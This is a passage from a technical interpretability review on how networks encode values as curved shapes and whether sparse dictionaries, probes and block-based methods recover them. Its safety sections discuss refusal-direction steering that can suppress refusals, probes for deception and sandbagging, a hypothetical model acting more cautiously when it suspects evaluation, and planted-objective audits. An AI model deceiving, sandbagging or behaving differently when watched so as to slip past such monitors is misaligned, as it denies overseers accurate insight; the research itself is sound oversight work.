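Anyone who claims that a network computes with a shape should name the operation, identify the layer and token where it happens, and intervene there. The clearest circle may appear only after the network has finished the calculation, as happens in Llama with the months of the year.

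Substituted values should come from natural activations and produce the specific outputs expected from the operation. Researchers should also check that the effect persists when later neurons stay within their normal ranges, although this will not detect every hidden pathway.

The shape also has to outperform simpler alternatives that replace the same part of the activation. The most important alternative is a straight direction, given how Qwen compares numbers. Another is the same curve fitted with its values in shuffled order, which would work just as well if the network treated the values as separate labels.

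The output needs enough possible answers to show a jump, and the endpoints should be far enough apart that the straight line between them leaves the curve. If following the line still works as well as following the curve, the bend between those points probably does not matter for the behaviour being tested.

Finally, a claim that the network uses a shape should explain parts of the network, as the account of line breaking explains the weights of Haiku's boundary heads. A smooth steering path cannot provide this evidence, because it shows that later layers respond to positions on a curve without showing what they do with those positions.

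## Safety-relevant behaviours that feature-by-feature inspection could overlook

Nobody appears to have shown that a sparse dictionary missed a dangerous behaviour because of the geometry between features. The concern extrapolates from harmless quantities, such as months and character counts, to states that matter more, such as a model's suspicion that someone is testing it. Researchers have measured the geometry of several safety-relevant states, but they have rarely examined the same states with a dictionary. Where they have compared dictionaries with plain linear probes, the dictionaries usually did worse, for reasons that seem to have little to do with curved geometry.

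### How many dimensions refusal has

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in activation space controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Moving the activation along this direction could make a model refuse harmless requests or stop it from refusing harmful ones. The result supported the linear representation hypothesis and suggested that one feature might be enough to monitor refusal.

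Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that several directions can control refusal. They searched models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families for cones in which every direction controls refusal. A cone contains every direction formed by adding a few perpendicular basis directions with no negative weights. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model, but control weakened as the cones grew. In Gemma 2 2B it dropped markedly above four dimensions, and in the Qwen family the smaller models lost it sooner.

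Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. When the researchers changed the activation along one refusal direction, activity along a perpendicular one also changed in later layers. They then searched for refusal directions that could each be changed without altering activity along the others at any layer, and found several, though each additional one had a weaker effect. In Gemma 2 2B, intervening on several of these at once had a larger effect than intervening on one, which suggests that they belong to partly separate mechanisms.

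The researchers trained all these directions towards the same target responses, and a trained direction can work through a route that the network doesn't normally use. The number five therefore measures how large a cone the search could produce, which may differ from the number of quantities that determine whether a model refuses.

A cone is also flat and suits a sparse dictionary well, since five features with strengths of zero or more can reproduce every point in a five-dimensional cone. As on the circle, an ℓ1 penalty would favour extra features inside it, so the dictionary could contain dozens of features that could all correctly be labelled "refusal". Someone who monitors only one of them could miss refusal, because a monitor on one basis direction would read zero if activity lay entirely along another. Wollschläger and colleagues did not establish whether ordinary prompts spread across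 the cone in this way.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, looked for the smallest subspace that can reliably both induce and suppress refusal, such that smaller subspaces do worse and larger ones add little. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one dimension was enough for the refusal of harmful requests. Different extraction methods gave different directions that controlled refusal similarly well. This fits both earlier studies, since a single direction suffices and more than one direction works.

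Refusal was harder to control when the model was instructed to refuse everything, even a request to explain how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Five-dimensional subspaces did not control this behaviour. In Llama, directions beyond the third added little, and attempts to suppress refusal failed in all four test settings. In Qwen, the interventions changed the refusals but also made the text incoherent. The subspace for harmful requests had little effect on these general refusals either.

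These tests show that five dimensions chosen by three particular methods were too few. A better choice of five or fewer might still work. Wang and colleagues also used different comparisons for the two kinds of refusal. For harmful requests, they compared activations at the end of harmful and harmless prompts, before any answer. For general refusal, they compared activations at the end of finished answers, some refusing and some helpful. An activation after a refusal may reflect that the model has refused, rather than what made it refuse.

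The first subspace's failure on general refusals suggests that the two kinds of refusal differ inside the model, even though they look alike in the text. A feature that researchers labelled "refusal" after studying harmful requests might therefore be inactive when the model declines for another reason. Neither study used a sparse dictionary, so nobody knows whether this happens.

### Time horizons, emotions and political slant

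*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, June 2026) examined how Qwen3-4B chooses between sooner and later rewards. Four methods for locating the responsible parts of the network pointed to layers 17 to 35. In these layers, time horizons from seconds to centuries form ordered clusters along a curve.

A simpler code replaces the curve just before the model answers. A few tokens mark the change from the user's turn to the model's. At the first of these tokens, activations that lead to the short-term choice overlap heavily with those that lead to the long-term choice. By the last, the two groups are cleanly separate. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that attention collapses a continuous time horizon into a binary preference.

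At that last token, two dictionary features, one for each preference, would probably describe the state well. They would not show how a horizon such as eight years leads to one preference or the other, because that depends on the curve a few tokens earlier. The researchers did not train a dictionary, and they studied the geometry in one model.

Their steering results are suggestive. Steering in a straight line at layer 22 raised the odds of a long-term completion over a short-term one about 3.4-fold. Stronger steering damaged the text, which the researchers attribute to moving activations off the curve. But strong steering can damage text for many reasons, and they did not compare it with steering along a curved path. A probe also predicted an unrelated quantity, the reliability of a chain of reasoning, with 95% accuracy from much the same layers, so those layers do not represent only time.

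Emotions could plausibly lie on a surface too, since they vary in both pleasantness and intensity. A post titled *Sparse Autoencoder Emotion Analysis in Gemma 3 1B* reports that Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, extracted directions for emotion concepts from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that these representations causally shape the model's behaviour, so a monitor for emotions would have something real to track. According to the post, if the directions for "excited" and "calm" are different but share no structure, a monitor or steering method that works for the emotions someone has tested may fail for the rest.

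Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, points out a weakness in the evidence for such structure. Researchers have reported emotional manifolds in several model families, but according to Keeman they always used texts with explicit emotion words. A network might therefore be responding to the word "devastated" rather than to a devastating situation. Word statistics alone can arrange months in a ring, so they might also arrange emotion words. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* avoids emotion words in its texts, but it studies the emotions a model expresses, while Keeman's objection concerns how a model processes emotions in its input.

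Bhalla and colleagues found two more shapes with some bearing on safety in Llama 3.1 8B. One orders text by political bias. The other, which they had not looked for, orders scientific text by its degree of measurement error and imprecision. They found both in groups of SAE features, so the dictionary had kept the shapes but split each one across several features. They describe a steering test for the weekdays but not for either of these shapes. The second shape concerns uncertainty in the subject matter. It is no evidence about how Llama represents its own doubts, because a model could describe a very imprecise measurement while being quite certain of its own answer.

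### Harmful intent and deception

If geometry made dictionaries miss dangerous states, we would expect a gap between dictionary-based probes and other methods on those states, and such gaps exist. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources. The test included disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat an alarming sentence in capitals.

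An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. A probe limited to one SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but was distinctly worse on the new kinds. An ordinary linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions was also significantly worse than the one on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded relevant information.

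Curvature is an unlikely explanation, because the ordinary probe's success shows that a single flat boundary in activation space separates harmful requests from harmless ones. An SAE encoder draws the same kind of boundary for each feature, so a single feature could have represented harmful intent, but training did not produce one. The training data was part of the reason, since continuing to train the SAEs on chat conversations closed about half the gap. Smith and colleagues could not say whether the model lacks a basic concept of harmful intent or the SAE failed to learn it.

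Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that the comparison tests whether a classifier does better when it depends on only a few concepts, rather than whether the dictionary is right. He expects that sparse probes might not generalise much better than ordinary ones even if an SAE divided activations perfectly into concepts that people understand. Another participant in the discussion suggested that the model may have its own category, slightly different from the test's definition of harmful intent. An SAE that found the model's category would then perform worse than a probe trained on the test's definition, even though the SAE described the model better.

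These objections explain the poor results of sparse probes better than they explain the information missing from the reconstruction. A probe on the reconstruction can use every direction the dictionary preserves, so its lower score does not come from choosing only a few features.

Smith and colleagues had experimented with a penalty on features that are active very often, because these tend to be hard to interpret. A participant in the discussion also pointed out that such features might be the basis directions of a multidimensional concept. Breaking them up could then raise interpretability scores while moving the dictionary further from the network's own structure, and a member of the team agreed that this was plausible. In the four-feature circle, for example, each feature is active on half the circle, so it would get a vague label such as "some days of the week". Seven separate day features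 would get much better labels, so a researcher who judged dictionaries by their labels would prefer the one that had split the circle.

Results on other tasks are similar to those on harmful intent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* finds that SAE probes sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a collection of those methods does not consistently improve results. Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* argues that such tests use clean, well-labelled data and may underestimate how well SAEs perform in realistic conditions. The objection is reasonable, though Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer.

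Deception is harder to detect than harmful intent, even with ordinary probes. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a linear probe on activations from Llama 3.1 8B in role-playing scenarios that invite deception. The probe's AUC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider trading datasets and 0.606 on a sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) dataset. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 on each.

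Yoo and Skapars found that a linear probe can transfer better when it uses only a few well-chosen directions. This is a simpler explanation for the poor transfer than deception lying on a surface that no linear probe can follow. They searched the 100 directions along which the training activations vary most for a small subset that would transfer best, and found that 8 to 15 directions were enough. With the right subset, a probe trained only on role-playing reached 0.929 on the harder insider trading dataset and 0.832 on sandbagging.

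That probe still reads a single straight direction, so a direction that worked well was there from the beginning. The role-playing examples had led the first probe to a worse one, apparently by rewarding features of the scenarios' wording. The search used labelled examples from the test datasets, so its scores are an upper limit for anyone without such labels. When a language model chose the directions from descriptions alone, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662.

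Different kinds of deception may also have different representations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that their best universal probe raised the AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception in hindsight raised it by 0.108. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses such findings to argue for more flexible probes and more varied training data. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) adds that linear probes may fail when deception is entangled with syntax or with a model's safety training.

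A dictionary could represent several separate kinds of deception by giving each kind its own features. Yoo and Skapars did not compare their probes with a dictionary-based one, so their study cannot show whether a dictionary would do this.

### Three kinds of state that could be hard to see

The concern about geometry is based on the calculations that researchers have traced, and on a guess that models handle more dangerous quantities in similar ways. Feature-by-feature inspection seems most likely to miss graded estimates, comparisons between two quantities, and behaviours too rare for a dictionary to have learned.

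A model's estimate of the probability that someone is testing it is a graded estimate. Suppose a model becomes more cautious once this probability, p, passes 0.2, and suppose a dictionary has a feature called "evaluation" with the strength

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(p-0.5)$$

At p = 0.3 the model has already changed its behaviour, but the evaluation feature is inactive, so someone inspecting the features would conclude that the model does not represent any chance that it is being evaluated. A TopK dictionary could produce the same mismatch if the evaluation feature is too weak to rank among the k strongest.

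In this invented case, the threshold causes the loss. The estimate needs only a straight line, and a probe could read it at every level. Curved or multidimensional shapes matter when the model divides its belief among several explanations, such as a safety test, a test of ability, a prank and a real emergency. A dictionary might then assign features to particular mixtures, as with the beliefs about hidden sources. The best label for such a feature might be "strange or contrived requests", which wouldn't show how much weight the model gives to each explanation.

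Inspection could overlook rare behaviours for a different reason, which is that the training data may contain too few examples for a feature to form. Bhalla and colleagues trained their Llama dictionaries on 500 million tokens. A state that occurs once per 100 million tokens would appear about five times, which is almost certainly too few. A behaviour with a secret trigger might not appear at all. Geometry would contribute only indirectly, if common manifolds take up features that rare concepts could have used. The results on harmful intent are the best evidence for this kind of failure, because the SAEs improved when the researchers trained them on relevant text.

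### Comparing a date with a cutoff

Suppose a company gives a model the current date and a cutoff, and the model treats certain files as confidential until the cutoff has passed. The company wants to know before release whether the model will always get this right. It inspects a dictionary on a few prompts and each time finds three active, correctly labelled features, one for the current date, one for the cutoff, and one for the verdict, either "too early" or "cutoff has passed".

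At least three rules could produce these features. The model could compare the full dates, including the year. It could compare only the month numbers, so any February comes before any June. Or it could place the months on a circle and check whether the current date is less than half a turn ahead of the cutoff. The table shows each rule's verdict.

| Current date | Cutoff | Full dates | Month numbers | Circle of months |
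|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | June 2026 | too early | too early | too early |
| September 2026 | June 2026 | passed | passed | passed |
| January 2027 | November 2026 | passed | too early | passed |
| February 2027 | June 2026 | passed | too early | too early |

The rules agree on the first two rows, so if the company tested only cases like these, it would see the same features whichever rule the model uses. In the last row, February 2027 is eight months after the cutoff. On a circle of twelve months, that is the same position as four months before the cutoff, so a model using the circle would wrongly keep the files confidential. If a cutoff made the model stricter instead, the same mistake would leave it too permissive.

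Adding more features to the dictionary doesn't solve this problem. Five years contain 60 months, which give 3,600 pairs of dates. Even if the dictionary had a correct feature for every month and both verdicts, an inspector couldn't predict the verdict for an untested pair from the labels alone. That requires knowing the operation that connects the dates to the verdict. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the corresponding operation for line lengths is a rotation built into attention heads. The rule need not involve a curve, since Qwen2.5-7B compares two-digit numbers along straight directions, but the labels wouldn't be enough to identify the rule in that case either.

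Someone who already suspects that the model is comparing dates with cutoffs could recover the rule by sorting the interactions between date and cutoff features, as with Haiku's line lengths. A pattern that repeats every twelve months would reveal the circle. Recovering the rule would be much harder if the two quantities were, for example, how closely someone seems to be watching and how serious a violation would be, because labels for those would have no obvious order.

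In the study of Qwen3-4B's temporal preferences, Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the model a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, along with a deadline for the result. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time, but the model still chose the larger one 47% to 53% of the time. Its choice depended mainly on the order of the two options.

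Qwen3-4B nevertheless represents time horizons in order, and a probe on its activations can read its preference almost perfectly. Finding features for "ten years" and "deadline in three years" would have suggested that the model compares the two. On these prompts, it apparently doesn't, or it ignores the result. Even a correct description of the geometry would not have revealed this failure without testing how the model uses it. Of the other 29 models the researchers tested, only leading commercial ones were consistent in at least 95% of cases.

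### What features would still reveal

In the calculations researchers have traced, the result of a geometric step usually reappears as a feature. Haiku, for example, has features for the number of characters left on a line and for sums ending in 5. A model that compares dates would probably also have a feature for the result of the comparison, because that result has to influence the words it writes.

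This is a strong reply for monitoring. A system that watches the verdict feature while the model runs can work without tracking how the model reached the verdict, so it could raise an alarm in February 2027 even if nobody had predicted the mistake. An audit before release is harder because auditors have to anticipate cases that haven't arisen yet.

The known cases may also make dictionaries look better than they are. Researchers traced Haiku's line breaking by following features, so they were more likely to find calculations whose results appear as features. In Qwen3-4B, by contrast, a graded horizon leads to a preference that seems to have two values, and a dictionary that captured the preference would miss the horizon behind it. That omission matters if someone wants to know what the model would do with a different horizon, and not only what it will do now.

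A feature can also show that a shape is present without being a good way to change it. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why steering with single features is often unreliable. If a feature covers only one stretch of a curve, increasing its strength pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it to the next value. A safety team could therefore find the right feature, fail to change the behaviour by steering with it, and wrongly conclude that the feature plays no part in the behaviour.

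The best practical argument for dictionaries comes from auditing. Marks and colleagues (2025) planted an objective in a language model, and dictionary features helped auditors find it. A linear probe could not have replaced the features at the start of such an audit, because training one requires examples of the behaviour, and the auditors did not know what behaviour to look for. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* acknowledges that poor probing results matter little to someone who uses SAEs only to discover unfamiliar features.

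Marks later qualified the auditing result, noting that semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, was a good alternative in the same exercise. He concluded that the training data were easier to understand without interpretability than researchers had thought. Real auditors won't always have access to the training data, so they may not be able to use semantic search.

He also thinks that looking for unknown problems accounts for only about a third of the value of interpretability, and that more of it lies in overseeing a model's reasoning when no data can isolate the part that matters. His example is distinguishing a model that reports its own beliefs from one that repeats the user's. Both give the same answer whenever the user is right, so ordinary training examples may not separate them. A dictionary could help if it had separate features for the model's own answer and the answer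 the user expects, because a person could then tell the features apart by their labels.

This example is a harder version of the date comparison. Finding features for both answers would show that the model represents them, but learning which one controls the reply, or how large a disagreement must be before the model defers to the user, would take a further step. If the model defers gradually, depending on how confident the user seems, the rule could involve two graded quantities, like the mean and spread that Llama represents on a curved surface. Nobody has shown that a model handles disagreement this way.

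A modified version of the planted-objective audit could test this concern. Researchers could train a model to misbehave only when one quantity in the prompt exceeds another by a certain amount, and check that a dictionary reconstructs the relevant activations well. One team of auditors would receive the labelled features, a second would also receive the fitted curves and the operation that compares them, and a third could only question the model. Each team would then predict the model's behaviour on pairs of values the team had not seen. If the first team did no better than the third and the second did much better, feature-by-feature inspection would have missed a dangerous behaviour because it left out the geometry between features.

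## Methods for recovering the shapes

When a dictionary has split a shape across several features, researchers can group those features afterwards or train a new dictionary whose basic unit can represent the whole shape. Unlike supervised multidimensional scaling, neither approach requires a list of candidate shapes.

### Grouping the features of an existing dictionary

Bhalla and colleagues group features by when they are active. For each activation, they set sᵢ to 1 if feature i is active and to −1 if it is not. They then fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, to the patterns:

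$$p(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i\,s_i + \sum_{i<j} s_i\,J_{ij}\,s_j\Big)$$

The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how features i and j depend on each other with every other feature held fixed. It is positive when the two tend to be active together, as expected if they jointly span a shape, and negative when one tends to be off while the other is on, as expected if they cover different stretches of a shape. The method groups features by the size of their couplings and ignores the sign, so it can find shapes that features represent in either way.

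Suppose a dictionary has features for cold weather, hot weather and beaches. Let the coupling be −1 between "cold" and "hot", 1 between "hot" and "beach", and 0 between "cold" and "beach". Let every hᵢ be zero, so that each feature is active half the time. "Cold" and "beach" are then in opposite states in 79% of activations, although they have no coupling. This association comes entirely from their couplings to "hot". When "hot" is active, "cold" is active 12% of the time, whether or not "beach" is active.

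The Ising model removes this indirect association, but "hot" is still coupled as strongly to "beach" as to "cold", even though only "hot" and "cold" belong to the temperature curve. Its couplings do not distinguish parts of one shape from separate topics that often occur together. Bhalla and colleagues therefore also check whether the strengths in each group vary mainly in a few dimensions, which should rule out some of the false groups.

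Grouping features with similar directions, as Engels and colleagues did to find the weekday circle, can fail because features that make up the same shape may point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared five grouping measures on nine features, three each for colours, weekdays and temperatures. Neither similarity of direction nor correlation between feature strengths separated the three sets. The clearest separation came from Ising couplings and from a much simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is. This small test gives little reason to prefer the Ising model to the simpler measure.

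On a Llama 3.1 8B dictionary with about 33,000 features, the method recovered the shapes already known to the researchers, for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for measurement error. The researchers still call the approach "a workaround, not a solution". Features that respond to several unrelated things blur the pattern of couplings, and the quality of the groups is limited by how well the dictionary divides the shape. The groups are least distinct in the dilution regime, where couplings within a shape have mixed signs, and the researchers place Llama's dictionaries in this regime. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) reports little success with similar methods on SAEs for vision models.

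### Dictionaries made of blocks

A block is a small set of directions that a dictionary switches on or off together. Dalili and Mahdavi use blocks in their subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA). For each activation, the encoder computes a few coordinates for every block, keeps the blocks whose coordinates are largest overall, and sets the others to zero. The coordinates in an active block can take any value, including negative ones, so a circle needs one block with two directions. Training minimises

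$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big\lVert \mathbf{x}-\sum_{k\in T(\mathbf{x})} D_kE_k\,\mathbf{x}\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k \lVert D_kE_k\rVert_*$$

Here T(**x**) is the set of active blocks, E_k computes the coordinates of block k, and D_k turns them back into an activation. The second term adds up how much each block's combined matrix stretches its input along each of its main directions. Penalising this total encourages blocks to drop unnecessary directions. In tests on synthetic data, the penalty worked only partly, lowering the effective number of dimensions in blocks for one-dimensional concepts from 7.1 to 4.2. Blocks for eight-dimensional concepts stayed at 7.9.

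SASA assumes that an activation is a sum of a few concepts, each in its own low-dimensional subspace, and that these subspaces are nearly perpendicular. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the best solution puts a single concept entirely in one block if the concept is spread evenly over a sphere, one block is active and the penalty is small enough. By contrast, they show that the ℓ1 penalty favours extra directions. Their proof for SASA does not cover several concepts at once.

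They compared SASA with three kinds of ordinary SAE on GPT-2. Every dictionary had 24,576 directions and used about 120 at a time, which for SASA meant 20 active blocks of six directions each. The table gives the best result among the ordinary SAEs for each measure.

| Measure | Best ordinary SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model performance kept after reconstruction | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Full absorption, first letters of words | 21.4% | 8.7% |
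| Mean absorption, families such as months or colours | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in identifying the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy of labels in predicting activity | 88.4% | 83.2% |

Absorption occurs when the main features for a concept are weak or inactive and other features represent it instead. The test on families favours SASA because it compares a block of six directions, counted as one unit, with single features. The first-letter test is better evidence because it scored single coordinates in every dictionary. The test of family members, such as which month a text mentions, is also reasonably fair because every dictionary could use at most six directions.

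SASA's reconstructions lost about four times as much of the model's performance as the best SAE's, though both losses were small. Its labels were also less accurate, probably because a block can represent too many things to describe in one phrase. For example, one GPT-2 block responds to days, months, years and seasons, with each category in its own region.

In Mistral 7B, an ordinary SAE had 77 features that responded to month names, while SASA had eight blocks that did. Two of these blocks accounted for 67% of the eight blocks' activity on those words, and in the main block the months formed a complete ring in calendar order. Removing the part of the activation in the month block's subspace lowered the probability of a month name from 86% to 41% on prompts that called for one. On other prompts, adding the block's steering vector at double strength raised the probability of a month name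 from 6% to 79%, while control vectors never raised it above 8%. These results show that the block affects whether Mistral names a month, but the tests did not move the activation from one month to another within the block.

### Goodfire's block-sparse featurizers

Goodfire said in May 2026 that it was working on new architectures for finding manifolds. In June, *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduced block-sparse featurizers (BSFs), which are very similar to SASA. The simplest version keeps the k largest blocks and minimises only the reconstruction error. Another version also makes the directions in each block perpendicular and uses the same matrix to encode and decode. A third replaces the fixed k with a penalty on the size of each block.

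A block's coordinates have no natural axes, because rotating them and the block's directions together leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Researchers therefore treat the overall size of the coordinates as the strength of the concept, then look for the directions in which the block's contributions vary most.

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun first tested BSFs on sums of known shapes. A single block explained 93% to 97% of the variance in its best-matching shape, compared with 53% for an ordinary SAE. They report that the SAE could use as many of its best features as the block had directions, so the comparison did not favour the block.

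They next trained BSFs on DINOv3, a vision model, and compared dictionaries by how many bits it takes to describe an activation. Grouping directions into blocks saves bits partly because there are fewer active units to identify. Picking out 64 active features from 32,768 takes about 664 bits. If the same directions come in blocks of four, picking out 16 active blocks from 8,192 takes about 164. Larger blocks need more bits for their coordinates, and the total was lowest for blocks of two to four directions. When the researchers allowed 16 directions per block, the average block used only about three. This estimate comes from images and may not apply to language.

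In the image classifier InceptionV1, earlier researchers had found separate neurons and SAE features for curves at different angles. One block covered every angle. Circles that go round once, twice and three times as a curve turns through 360 degrees accounted for 89% of the variance in the block's contribution. The circle that goes round twice explains why some of the neurons respond the same way to a curve turned by 180 degrees. In the image generator SDXL, changing the position within a "pretzel" block changed how the pretzel was twisted. This is better evidence for positions within a block than SASA's steering test, but it doesn't show how SDXL computes with them.

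Jerpelea and Ananthram tested the version with perpendicular directions on 128 synthetic concepts, half of them curved. When the concepts occurred independently, single blocks explained an average of 77% of the variance in their matching concepts. Single SAE features explained 36%, and groups of SAE features formed after training explained 60% or 65%, depending on the grouping method. When some concepts tended to occur together, the two grouping methods fell to 41% and 59%, while the blocks stayed at 77%. So grouping features by their activity has the weakness we saw with "hot" and "beach", and blocks seem to avoid it.

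A shape can still be split across blocks. Some concepts ended up in two blocks even when the dictionary had exactly one block per concept, and different training runs split different concepts. The two blocks usually held perpendicular parts of the shape instead of separate stretches. When the researchers allowed eight active blocks for data with four active concepts, every concept split. Making overlapping blocks compete during training raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. When the researchers mixed blocks of different sizes, none of their four training schemes assigned concepts to blocks of the right size. In the vision models DINOv3 and CLIP, most features were split among several blocks.

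*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026), a November follow-up, also notes that training may not gather a concept in a block even when the block has enough room for it. It uses information about objects in images to guide the blocks. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies BSFs to models that control robots and reports that the BSFs capture the geometry better than SAEs do. Fel, Kowal and Byun expect other kinds of model to need other designs, and doubt that blocks will suit every domain.

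### Dividing activation space into regions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into regions with a mixture of factor analysers (MFA). In this model, an activation in region k has the form

$$\mathbf{x}=\boldsymbol{\mu}_k+W_k\mathbf{z}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

where **μ**_k is the region's centre, the columns of W_k are the main directions of variation around it, **z** holds the position along them and **ε** is noise. Each region is therefore a flattened cloud with a bell-shaped density. If region k contains a share π_k of the activations and its cloud has covariance C_k, training minimises

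$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\,\log\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{x}\mid\boldsymbol{\mu}_k, C_k)$$

This makes the observed activations as probable as possible under the model, whereas an SAE minimises reconstruction error.

The researchers trained MFAs with up to 32,000 regions, each with ten directions, on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. One Llama region covers film and book genres. Moving an activation to the region's centre makes words such as "thriller" and "sitcom" more likely, and moving it along directions within the region shifts the prediction towards fantasy or television.

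To test whether these parts affect the model's answers, the researchers used a benchmark that swaps part of an activation between prompts. They used labelled examples to select which parts of each dictionary to swap. The table shows accuracy for two of the variables. For comparison, it also includes distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace on labels.

| Variable and model | SAE | MFA | Distributed alignment search |
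|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma | 72% | 86% | 84% |
| Continent, Llama | 71% | 82% | 81% |
| Position of the right answer in a list, Gemma | 65% | 80% | 92% |
| Position of the right answer in a list, Llama | 66% | 71% | 92% |

In Gemma, the regions' centres alone did as well as the full MFA on continents, but on list positions accuracy fell from 80% to 39%. The position within a region therefore holds information that the model uses. In steering tests, the median score for MFA centres was roughly twice that for SAEs in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, though MFA centres did not do better than SAEs at Llama's earlier layer.

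Shafran and colleagues also report that 96% of an MFA decomposition is interpretable, compared with 29% for SAEs, but they tested the two differently. Judges assessed an MFA's offset from the centre as a whole, by comparing the activation with its neighbours, whereas each SAE feature had to match an existing written description.

Large concepts still spread across several regions. Emotions, for example, occupy neighbouring regions for happiness, surprise and so on. In a sample of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. An MFA can therefore split a long curve into pieces, much as an SAE does, though the pieces are larger. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts, may underrate MFA because it represents each concept by its single best region.

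A more serious limitation is that an MFA assigns each activation to one region, while the other methods treat it as a sum of several concepts. As with SpaDE's learned points, a region may have to represent a combination of concepts, such as a cold Tuesday. In the Llama comparison by Bhalla and colleagues, an MFA explained about 55% of the variance, while ordinary SAEs explained about 85%. On Fel and colleagues' synthetic sums, the best-matching region explained 38% of a shape's variance, which rose to 88% when they changed the method to add contributions from several regions.

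### Quadratic features, hierarchies and token order

Dooms and Gauderis (2025) proposed another kind of unit in *Finding manifolds with bilinear autoencoders*. A bilinear feature multiplies two weighted sums of the activation, so its value is a quadratic function, such as

$$(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x})^2+(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x})^2$$

which adds two such products. If **u** and **v** are perpendicular directions of length one, this sum is the same at every point of a circle centred on the origin in their plane. It can therefore help to detect the whole circle, which one weighted sum cannot do. Quadratic equations also describe the rippled loop of character counts, because cos 2θ equals cos²θ − sin²θ. But a value that stays constant around a shape gives no information about position on it, so reading the weekday or the count would take further features.

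Matching-pursuit SAEs, from Costa and colleagues (2025), keep single directions but change how the encoder selects them. The encoder finds the feature that best matches the activation, subtracts that feature's contribution, and compares what remains with the dictionary again:

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1}=\mathbf{r}_t-(\mathbf{d}_{i}\cdot\mathbf{r}_t)\,\mathbf{d}_{i}$$

Here **r**ₜ is what remains after t steps, and **d**ᵢ is the unit-length direction that best matches it. Subtracting one match at a time suits hierarchical features. If the "labrador" direction overlaps with "dog", an ordinary encoder may activate "labrador" slightly on every dog. A matching-pursuit encoder can subtract "dog" first, and on a text about dogs in general nothing would be left to activate "labrador". The method assumes that the best match at each step is a sensible one to remove. Jerpelea and Ananthram warn that the method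 can encourage features that merge several concepts.

The recovery theorem of Bhalla and colleagues relies on a similar step-by-step encoder, so this design removes one gap between the theorem and practice. But a dictionary that has tiled a circle would still represent different parts of it with separate features.

An ordinary SAE treats each token's activation as a separate example. Two newer designs, one from Lubana and colleagues (2025) and one from Bhalla and colleagues, also use token order, which helps them find features that describe longer stretches of text. Token order could in principle help recover curves too. For example, Haiku's ten counting features become active one after another as a line of text fills up, which suggests that they belong together and in what order.

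### From a shape to the operation on it

A recovered shape shows how a network stores a value, but not what the network does with it. For example, a perfect copy of Llama's circle of months would not show that the model adds months in base 10. Goodfire calls finding manifolds "only half the battle" because the manifolds represent the data, and researchers still have to find the operations the network performs on it.

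Those operations depend on the network's weights, so some researchers decompose the weights instead of the activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) gives three conditions for the parts. They must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed to reproduce the network's behaviour on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. A part is therefore an operation the network performs, such as a step in an attention head, rather than something it represents.

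In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) developed a stricter version called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and applied it to a small language model. If a part seems unnecessary for an input, removing it should leave the output almost unchanged. But some parts can compensate for the loss of others, so removing them one at a time or at random can make too many look unnecessary. VPD therefore searches for the combination of seemingly unnecessary parts whose removal changes the output most, and even that change should be small. The researchers found this search important for identifying which parts matter, and think explanations from less demanding methods may be unreliable.

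VPD also works on attention layers, which have been hard to analyze with SAEs and transcoders. That matters for geometry because Haiku compares a character count with the line width inside attention heads. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the parts of attention layers have interpretable roles and typically span several heads. The researchers also directly tested what the weights do by editing them by hand to change the model's algorithm.

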